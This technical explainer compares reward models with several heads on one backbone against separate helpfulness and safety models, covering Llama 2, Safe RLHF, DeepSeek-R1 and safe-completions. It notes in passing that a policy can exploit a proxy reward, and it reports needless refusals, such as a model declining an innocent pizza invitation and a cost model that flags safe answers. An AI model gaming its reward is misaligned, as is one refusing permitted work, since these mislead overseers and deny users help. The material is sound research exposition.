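# One Shared Reward Model with Several Heads, or a Separate Reward Model for Each Objective

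## What is a reward model with several outputs, and what are the alternatives?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that estimates how a person would judge the response. Developers use it to train large language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot grade every response a language model produces during training, so they judge a sample, and the reward model learns from those judgements to score the rest.

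A response can be helpful but unsafe, or correct but far too long. Each quality that a developer wants to score is called an attribute. To score several attributes, the developer can build one network with several outputs or train a separate network for each attribute. A third option is to train one network with a single output on judgements about all the attributes at once.

### From human judgements to a score

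*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point. Drift matters because the reward model is only a proxy, and with enough optimisation the language model can find responses that score well without being good.

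Most preference data consists of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks one. Call the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the annotator picks the first:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

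Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which is the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one. The model then gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the chosen response scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it stays the same if we add 10 to every score, or a different amount for each prompt. Scores trained with this loss can therefore be used to rank responses to the same prompt, but not to compare responses to different prompts.

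Some datasets hold ratings instead. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA had at least three annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn such ratings by regression. If $a_k$ is the annotators' rating on attribute $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's prediction, the squared-error loss over $K$ attributes is

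$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_k(x,y) - a_k\big)^2$$

This loss needs no second response, and it trains the model to give scores in the units of the rating scale. It also uses the size of the gap between ratings, which is lost when a developer converts them into comparisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that after this conversion, a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. However, good attribute ratings are scarce, and plain comparisons are much easier to collect, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*.

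### Three designs

A reward model has two parts, a backbone and a smaller head. The backbone is a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) that reads the prompt and response and turns them into a vector of features, usually a few thousand numbers. Developers normally take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with the head, a small layer that turns the features into a score. The simplest head multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds up the results. Below, $f_\theta(x,y)$ is the feature vector for prompt $x$ and response $y$, $\theta$ stands for the backbone's weights and $w$ for the head's.

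The mixed-data scalar model has one backbone and one head, and its training data pools comparisons about different attributes:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top f_\theta(x,y)$$

In an early and influential example from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers did two tasks. In one, they asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which then counted as the rejected one. The researchers collected the two datasets separately and trained a single-output model on the mixture.

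A multi-head reward model keeps the single backbone and gives each attribute its own head:

$$r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top f_\theta(x,y), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

The HelpSteer2 reward models work this way, with one linear layer that converts the features into five scores. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), a recent version by Wang, Wu and colleagues, attaches five heads to one frozen backbone to score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. One pass through the backbone yields all five scores. The training ratings come from two AI models rather than from people. The separate scores are meant to help developers diagnose problems. A fluent but inaccurate answer and a correct but incomplete one can get the same scalar score, and a developer can't tell them apart from that score alone.

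Separate reward models give each attribute a backbone as well as a head:

$$r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top f_{\theta_k}(x,y), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

In the notation, only the subscript on $\theta$ changes. The models may start as copies of the same pretrained network, but they share no weights after fine-tuning begins. Meta's Llama 2 and Peking University's Safe RLHF both used separate models for helpfulness and safety. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) also trained one model on judgements of helpfulness and an independent one on judgements of harm.

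A multi-head model can use Bradley–Terry loss on every head, squared error on every head, or a combination, so the loss does not determine the design. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use one backbone with a head for overall preference, trained with Bradley–Terry loss, and a set of attribute heads, trained with squared error.

### Separate labels, separate outputs, separate weights

Choosing between one reward model and several involves three separate decisions: whether annotators judge each attribute separately, whether the model produces a separate score for each, and whether each attribute has its own backbone weights. The table also includes the simplest arrangement, in which annotators weigh all the attributes and report one overall preference.

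| Design | Separate labels | Separate outputs | Separate backbone weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model trained on overall preferences | No | No | No |
| Mixed-data scalar model | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-head reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate reward models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

How to label the data is a separate decision from which design to train. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, for example, annotators compared responses once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also gave a single preference that weighed the two against each other. A developer with the separate labels can still train any of the last three designs in the table.

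The distinction matters most for interpreting experiments. If two separate models outperform a scalar model trained on mixed data, the result doesn't show whether the extra output or the extra backbone helped. The experiment also needs a multi-head model as a control, because it has several outputs but only one backbone.

Some experiments vary one decision while holding the backbone fixed. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built reward models for a system that handles images as well as text, all on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone. One version had a single head, and another had parallel heads for helpfulness and harmlessness plus a weighted total. Among pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 points, the single-head version ranked 79.1% in the same order as the weighted label, and the parallel version 96.3%. The parallel version was also trained on the separate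 ratings, so its lead reflects richer labels as well as extra outputs. Neither version had a second backbone, so separate weights played no part in the difference.

An experiment can also change only whether the weights are shared, keeping the kinds of output the same. As a baseline for their shared-backbone model, Zhang and colleagues trained the overall-preference scorer and the attribute scorer as two independent models and combined their scores afterwards. This comparison bears directly on the choice between multi-head and separate models, though the objectives were general quality and its components rather than helpfulness and safety.

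### A pair on which the labels disagree

The choice is hard for helpfulness and safety because they sometimes favor different responses. A conflict pair is two responses to the same prompt where the more helpful one is less safe. For example, if a user makes a dangerous request, response A might refuse and response B might answer in full. An annotator judging helpfulness would correctly pick B, and one judging safety would correctly pick A.

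In many pairs, helpfulness and safety do not conflict. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) sorts pairs by whether the more helpful response is safe and whether the less helpful one is. Only one of the four combinations is a conflict, where the more helpful response is unsafe and the less helpful one is safe. Yes-or-no safety labels allow only this kind of conflict. If annotators instead say which of two responses is more harmful, as they did for PKU-SafeRLHF, two unsafe responses can also form a conflict pair.

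Some invented ratings on a 0-to-4 scale make the example concrete:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A (refuses) | 1 | 4 |
| B (answers in full) | 3 | 0 |

A model with a single output gives each response one score. Let $\Delta$ be B's score minus A's. The model agrees with the helpfulness label only if $\Delta$ is positive and with the safety label only if $\Delta$ is negative, so no amount of training can make it agree with both.

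Where $\Delta$ ends up depends on the mix of labels. Suppose a share $q$ of the comparisons on this pair concern helpfulness and the rest concern safety. The average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and it is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. With 60% helpfulness labels, $\Delta$ settles at about 0.41 and the dangerous answer comes out on top. With 40% it settles at −0.41 and the refusal wins. The developer has made a decision about safety by choosing how much of each kind of data to collect, perhaps without noticing.

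*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input. When a developer pools helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the question each annotator was answering becomes hidden context. Bradley–Terry training then orders responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory of the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Squared-error regression instead converges on the average rating. In the example with 60% helpfulness labels, A averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and B averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, so regression puts A, the refusal, first, while Bradley–Terry put it second. The rankings differ because the comparisons recorded that B won more often but not how badly it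 lost on safety.

These results assume that both kinds of label fall on the same sort of prompt, which is often not the case. In Anthropic's data, the harmlessness comparisons came from deliberate attempts to provoke harm, so the prompt strongly indicated which standard applied, and a single-output model could learn to favour refusals there and full answers elsewhere. Bai and colleagues report roughly that behaviour from their mixture. A scalar model can thus handle many dangerous requests sensibly, but its single score cannot show that response B is more helpful and response A is safer.

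With two outputs, one response can score higher on helpfulness and the other on safety. Let $\delta = f_\theta(x,B) - f_\theta(x,A)$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. A single head computes one number, $w^\top\delta$, whose sign gives a single ranking. Two heads on the same backbone have different weights, so $w_{\text{help}}^\top\delta$ can be positive while $w_{\text{safe}}^\top\delta$ is negative. Two separate models can also produce these opposite signs. Either design can give the refusal 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and the full answer 3 and 0.

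Reinforcement learning usually requires a single number, so the developer still has to combine the scores. With a weighted average, response B wins if helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight. ProbeRM takes the plain mean of its five scores. For ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues trained a small extra network to set the weights based on the prompt. They wanted safety to count for more when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response. These methods work the same way whether the scores come from one backbone or two.

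Needing two scores does not by itself justify using two models. A second backbone is worth adding only if its effect on the features is useful. In a multi-head model that trains its backbone, every update for safety also changes the features that the helpfulness head uses. This may cause interference, where training the shared weights on one attribute lowers accuracy on another, or positive transfer, where it raises accuracy. Separate models rule out both effects. Adapters, which add a small set of weights for each attribute to a common backbone, fall between a fully shared model and separate models.

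## Why did Llama 2 and Safe RLHF use separate helpfulness and safety models?

Meta and a group at Peking University used separate models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. In 2023, Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2, its openly released language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Later that year, the Peking University group built a method called Safe RLHF around a similar pair. These two systems made separate models a standard choice. Both groups ended up with language models safer and more helpful than the ones they started from, but neither compared its pair with a multi-head model, so their results don't show whether they needed the second backbone.

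### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta's annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). An annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and picked the better response. The annotator then rated how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, each with its own guidelines. For safety, they focused on adversarial prompts.

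In the safety task, annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe. In 18% of pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The researchers left out pairs where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer response.

Anthropic's earlier work had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off. Touvron and colleagues expected a single reward model to have difficulty with both, so they trained two, the Helpfulness RM and the Safety RM. Both started from the same chat model checkpoint, which gave them the same knowledge as the language model they would score. A reward model with less knowledge might have given high scores to invented facts because it couldn't detect them.

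Llama 2 trained two scalar reward models with separate weights, but used a mixture of helpfulness and safety data for each. The Helpfulness RM's mixture was all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and open-source datasets. The Safety RM's mixture was 90% safety data (all of Meta's safety comparisons plus Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons) and 10% helpfulness data. That 10% was especially useful on pairs in which both responses were safe, which is a small case of positive transfer within a model meant only for safety.

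Both models used a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that takes account of how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. It subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap between the scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

In one variant, the margin $m$ was 3 for pairs rated "significantly better" and 0 for pairs rated "negligibly better". If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3, so training with the margin keeps pushing the scores apart. This variant raised the Helpfulness RM's accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall.

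Touvron and colleagues then tested each model on both attributes. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Test set | Safety RM | Helpfulness RM |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Safety | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta Helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Each Llama 2 reward model did best on its own attribute, but on Meta's data the Safety RM trailed by 7.0 points on helpfulness, while the Helpfulness RM trailed by only 1.7 on safety. The data mixtures probably explain some of this difference, since the Helpfulness RM was trained on a good deal of safety data and the Safety RM on little helpfulness data. Both gaps were wider on pairs where annotators rated one response "significantly better". On those pairs, the Safety RM scored 94.3% on safety and 64.6% on helpfulness, compared with 89.9% and 80.7% for the Helpfulness RM.

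Touvron and colleagues suggest that the tension between helpfulness and safety may confuse a reward model during training. A single model would have to pick the better response and also work out whether the prompt was adversarial, so they conclude that using two models makes the task easier. That may be right, but their tables include no jointly trained model. To test the explanation, they would have needed to train a third model on all the data, preferably with two heads, and score it on the same test sets. The cross-tests show that a model specialised for safety scores helpfulness poorly, but not that a model trained for both would do worse than two specialists.

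### An extra loss for the safety model

The two models also differed in their losses. The researchers gave the Safety RM an additional classification loss, which used the safe and unsafe labels to teach it to tell the two kinds of response apart. They measured its effect on Meta's safety test set:

| Measure (%) | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, preferred response safe and the other unsafe | 93.0 | 94.3 |
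| Accuracy, both responses safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Accuracy, both responses unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Recall of unsafe responses | 73.0 | 90.4 |

Recall, here the share of unsafe responses that score below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, improved far more than accuracy did. A ranking loss only requires the safer response to score higher than the other, so two unsafe responses can both get high scores. The classification loss penalises a high score for any unsafe response, regardless of the response it is compared with.

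The breakdown also explains why the overall accuracy looks so low. The Safety RM was almost always right when comparing a safe response with an unsafe one. But most of the safety pairs contained two safe responses or two unsafe ones, and on those pairs it did only a little better than chance.

Without the extra loss, the Safety RM would have led the Helpfulness RM by 0.9 points on this test set instead of 1.7. A developer could put the same loss on the safety head of a multi-head model, so the other 0.8 points aren't evidence for a second backbone.

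### From two scores to one reward

Touvron and colleagues give examples that their two reward models score very differently. In one, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up, and the response explains the steps. The Helpfulness RM scores it 0.98 and the Safety RM 0.21. In another, a user asks how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the response refuses. It gets 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

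Two scores can also reveal a needless refusal. The researchers asked versions of the chat model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, then invited her out for a slice. One version accepted cheerfully and scored 0.74 for safety and 0.91 for helpfulness. A version tuned on all the safety data declined, saying such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting. It scored nearly the same for safety, 0.70, but only 0.04 for helpfulness.

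To get a single reward, Meta chose between the two scores rather than averaging them. The researchers had tagged the prompts in their dataset that might draw out unsafe responses. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the rule was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Llama 2 then converted the selected score from the 0-to-1 scale back to an unbounded one and standardised it. This made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

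Under this rule, the reward for the Ponzi answer is based on its safety score of 0.21 if the prompt is tagged. Otherwise it is based on the helpfulness score of 0.98, because 0.21 is above the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. If the same rate held for untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe responses to them would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone. A higher threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have overridden the helpfulness score for more safe responses.

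### Safe RLHF's reward model and cost model

Meta's rule depends on a fixed threshold and on tags that researchers assigned in advance. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted the balance between helpfulness and safety to adjust itself during training. They criticised earlier systems with several reward models, including Llama 2, because developers had to tune the balance by hand.

In Safe RLHF, annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

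Dai and colleagues trained two independent models on these labels. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model learns from the harmlessness data, and a higher cost means a more harmful response. Let $y_+$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one. Let $s$ be +1 for a response that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The loss for the cost model $C$ is

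$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_+)-C(x,y_-)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_+\,C(x,y_+)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_-\,C(x,y_-)\big)$$

The first term is a Bradley–Terry loss on the ranking. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it. If a harmful response has a cost of 2 and a harmless one has a cost of −1, the total loss is 0.49. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, but it raises the harmless response's cost to 1 and the total loss to 1.38. The harmfulness labels therefore fix the zero point of the scale, which comparisons alone can't do.

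The classification terms also fit the Bradley–Terry model if one imagines a virtual response $y_0$ on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The probability that a response $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is then $\sigma(C(x,y)-0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$. A "harmful" label works like a comparison that judged $y$ more harmful than $y_0$, and a "harmless" label like one that judged it less harmful. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the loss uses only its cost.

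Safe RLHF needs the fixed zero because it treats safety as a constraint. It trains the language model to maximise reward while keeping average cost below a limit. The training algorithm maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and updates $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is over the limit, which gives safety more weight relative to helpfulness, and falls when the average cost is under it. Because the constraint applies to the average, individual responses can still be unsafe.

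Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. In each round they collected new preferences and trained new reward and cost models. On held-out data, the reward models ranked 76% to 78% of pairs correctly for helpfulness, and the cost models ranked 74% to 76% correctly for harm. The cost models also classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. For evaluation, the researchers trained another reward model and cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. These ranked 74.0% of pairs correctly for helpfulness and 70.4% for harm, and the cost model classified 85.8% of responses correctly. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges rated the final model well above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness.

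### What Safe RLHF's experiments compared

To show the benefit of separation, Dai and colleagues asked annotators to give a single overall preference for responses from the first round. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for separate helpfulness labels and 66.53% for separate safety labels. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. People evidently find it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately than to combine them into one preference. This is good evidence for collecting separate labels, but a multi-head model can also be trained on them.

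The researchers also used the overall preferences to train a language model in the conventional way. It became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The two methods differ in three ways, shown in the first two rows of the table. The third row shows another of the researchers' baselines.

| Training method | Labels | Scoring models | How training balances the objectives |
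|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Separate | Reward model and cost model | $\lambda$ adjusts during training |
| Conventional RLHF | One overall preference | One reward model | Annotators balance them in their labels |
| Reward shaping | Separate | Reward model and cost model | Fixed weight on cost |

Conventional RLHF might have done worse because of its labels, its single score or its lack of a safety constraint. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the number of backbones is only part of the single-score explanation.

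Reward shaping uses the same two kinds of model as Safe RLHF but subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate multiples of 1 and 2 still gave smaller gains than Safe RLHF. Some of Safe RLHF's advantage therefore comes from the way it adjusts $\lambda$, which would work equally well with costs from a second head. The comparison doesn't include a shared backbone with a reward head and a cost head, trained on the same labels and used with the same constraint.

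Safe RLHF also tested the cost model's loss by replacing the model's costs with the raw outputs of a plain safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. The researchers concluded that the cost model needs the rankings as well as the labels, because the rankings give the language model a direction in which to improve.

### The objection that the cost model penalises harmless responses

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* and blame the rankings. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the ranking term still pushes up the cost of the slightly riskier one. Pandit and colleagues argue that this can move a harmless response into the unsafe region, because $K$ responses have only $K$ safety labels but form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the comparisons increasingly outweigh the labels as $K$ grows.

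They illustrate the problem with two harmless responses. The safer one has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has an adjustable cost $C_2$. Their loss contains $N = K(K-1)/2$ ranking terms and $K$ label terms:

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2+0.9) - K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

Five responses make ten pairs, so $N$ is twice $K$. The loss is then smallest at a cost of about 0.1, which counts as unsafe even though the label is "safe".

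The calculation is correct for that loss, but Safe RLHF uses a different one. Dai and colleagues include the label terms in the loss for every pair, so a response that appears in ten comparisons contributes its label ten times. The ranking and label terms then have equal weight, and the best value of $C_2$ satisfies $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-0.9-C_2)$, which gives $C_2 = -0.45$. This value is on the safe side and doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. The ranking term still pulls the harmless response closer to the boundary, where an imperfect network could more easily misclassify it. In a second worked example, Pandit and colleagues put the safe response in the position that Safe RLHF uses for the more harmful one, which makes a correct ranking look like a serious mistake.

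Their measurements are more troubling for Safe RLHF. They scored 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF language model with both the Safe RLHF cost model and their own. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 as safe. Theirs rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those, so the Safe RLHF cost model must have flagged at least 620 responses that the experts considered safe. For example, it flagged a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", which suggests that it reacted to alarming words rather than to what the response meant.

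Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern on XSTest, an independent set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Safe RLHF cost model's verdicts on responses from its own language model scored 0.07. The new cost model's verdicts scored 0.91, and the human experts' verdicts scored 0.89.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 85.8% classification accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. Either the new prompts differ sharply from the original test data or the two groups applied the cost model differently. Pandit and colleagues also took the prompts for the 1,000-response test from a dataset they had curated, partly from Safe RLHF's own prompts. They curated the training data for their own cost model too, which probably helped it on that test, though not on XSTest. Even so, a cost model that treats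 safe answers as harmful would train a language model to avoid them, which is a serious weakness if the finding holds up.

Their remedy keeps separate reward and cost models. They trained the new cost model purely as a classifier, on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, and replaced the adjustable $\lambda$ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the resulting language model to Safe RLHF more often than the reverse, both for harmlessness (677 to 455, with 40 ties) and for helpfulness (602 to 503, with 67 ties). Since the cost model and the penalty changed together, the result doesn't show how much either contributed. The dispute is about how to train a safety score, which would also have to be decided for a safety head on a shared backbone.

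### What later developers chose

Meta later dropped Llama 2's separate reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one reward model "covering different capabilities", which Meta trained on all its preference data. The paper's breakdown of that data lists general English, coding, multilingual tasks, and reasoning and tools, but has no safety category. Meta also removed the margin from the loss because it helped less as the dataset grew.

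The reward model had a smaller role in Llama 3. It picked the best of several candidate responses, usually between 10 and 30, and Meta fine-tuned the language model on those responses. For the final stage, Meta used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference pairs without scores from a reward model. Meta also tried reinforcement learning but found that it needed more computing power and performed worse. A developer who doesn't use reward scores in the final stage doesn't need a rule like Llama 2's and has less reason to maintain two reward models.

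Another Meta team returned to separate models a year later. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three reward models: a 70-billion-parameter model for helpfulness, an 8-billion-parameter model for safety, and an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart emoji. The helpfulness and safety models learned from comparisons by expert annotators, while the emoji model learned from a million yes-or-no records of what users of Meta's chatbot had done. Each reward model had its own set of prompts during reinforcement learning, and the team found it important that these prompts resemble the model's training data.

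The emoji model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues left the bias in place and relied on the safety model to counteract it. They fixed the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts. At the highest weight, 0.3, heart reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. Optimising strongly for hearts could also make the language model end its responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A developer might therefore want to control each score separately, though Han and colleagues could also have done that with separate heads.

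DeepSeek also used separate helpfulness and safety reward models to train its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average preference. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Its training used no ranking loss, an approach that Pandit and colleagues later recommended for cost models.

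DeepSeek's helpfulness and safety reward models also took different inputs. R1 writes out its reasoning before its final answer. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored both parts, to catch harmful content anywhere. This weakens the case for a shared backbone, which would have to process two different inputs and could no longer produce both scores in a single pass.

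DeepSeek avoided having to combine the scores by assigning every general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset and scoring each response with only the matching model. A response to a safety prompt therefore received no reward for being helpful, and a flat refusal could score as well as a careful partial answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recommends a similar split, with a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones.

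OpenAI took the other route and scored both qualities on every safety-related prompt. For the training method they call safe-completions, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An unsafe response with $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. If the ratings from the earlier example are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the refusal gets 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the full answer gets 0.75 × 0 = 0. A third response that gave general information without the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward would be 0.6, higher than either of the others. Explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives also raise the helpfulness score, so the language model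 can still get a good reward when it has to decline.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with safe-completions and one with the older approach of either refusing or complying. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which may be innocent or dangerous depending on the detail they call for, and about as safe on the rest. The experiment compares training methods rather than reward-model designs. Yuan and colleagues call the scorer a "two-component reward model" and also refer to "both RMs", but they don't say in their description of the method whether the two share any weights.

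The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that replaces the trained safety score with a judge, which labels how the language model behaved on both harmful and harmless tasks. The judge receives extra information that depends on the task. It gets the earlier turns for multi-turn conversations, the harmful intent behind the attack for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and the earlier turns and the unsafe action for agent tasks. During reinforcement learning, Beam tended to get better at refusing harmful requests and worse at complying with harmless ones, and a later training stage reversed both trends.

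## How is a reward model with one backbone and several heads built and trained?

A developer chooses which backbone features the heads take as input and what kind of head to use. Each head has its own loss, and training minimises the sum of these losses. The developer also chooses whether to train the backbone too or only the heads. If only the heads are trained, training on one attribute can't interfere with another.

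### What the heads read

A transformer produces a feature vector for every token (a word or part of a word), but a head takes one vector for the whole response. Most developers use the last token's vector because it is the only one that can reflect the entire response. In these language models, each token's features depend only on that token and the ones before it. The HelpSteer2 models and ArmoRM both use the last token's vector.

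The alternative is pooling, which combines the vectors of many tokens. Mean pooling averages them. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights. If $h_t$ is the vector for token $t$ and $u$ is a learned vector, then

$$z = \sum_t \beta_t h_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{\exp(u^\top h_t)}{\sum_j \exp(u^\top h_j)}$$

The best choice may depend on the attribute, as Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, argue. A maths answer often stands or falls on its last line, which favours the last token. A harmful answer may end with a disclaimer, and the last token's features may then reflect the disclaimer more than the harm. To test this, they trained single-score reward models that differed only in pooling and measured pairwise accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models:

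| Backbone | Safety, last token (%) | Safety, mean (%) | Maths, last token (%) | Maths, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80.8 | 85.8 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 82.6 | 66.6 | 66.0 |

Mean pooling helped on safety and made almost no difference on maths, so the results support the safety half of the argument much more than the maths half. On a third, smaller backbone, the last-token version scored 34.4% overall, well below chance, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair comparison.

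The heads in a multi-head model can use different methods. The safety head could use the mean of the token vectors and the correctness head the last token's vector, and both vectors would come from the same pass through the backbone.

### Linear heads and their losses

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model with five linear heads. Linear heads add very few weights to a model. ArmoRM has 19 of them, each reading 4,096 features, for a total of about 78,000 weights, compared with 8 billion in the backbone. A linear head can only compute a weighted sum of the features the backbone produces.

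If $L_k$ is the loss for attribute $k$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k L_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ sets how much the attribute counts in training. The HelpSteer2 models use squared error with equal weights.

The training weights $\lambda_k$ are different from the weights that later combine the scores into a single reward. When Wang and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model to train language models, they computed the reward as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence and ignored the other two scores. They chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, which they also used to evaluate the reward model. A developer can change the weights in this formula at any time, but changing $\lambda_k$ requires retraining the reward model.

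Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with the length of the response, so Wang and colleagues adjusted them before combining them. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

### When a response has only some of the labels

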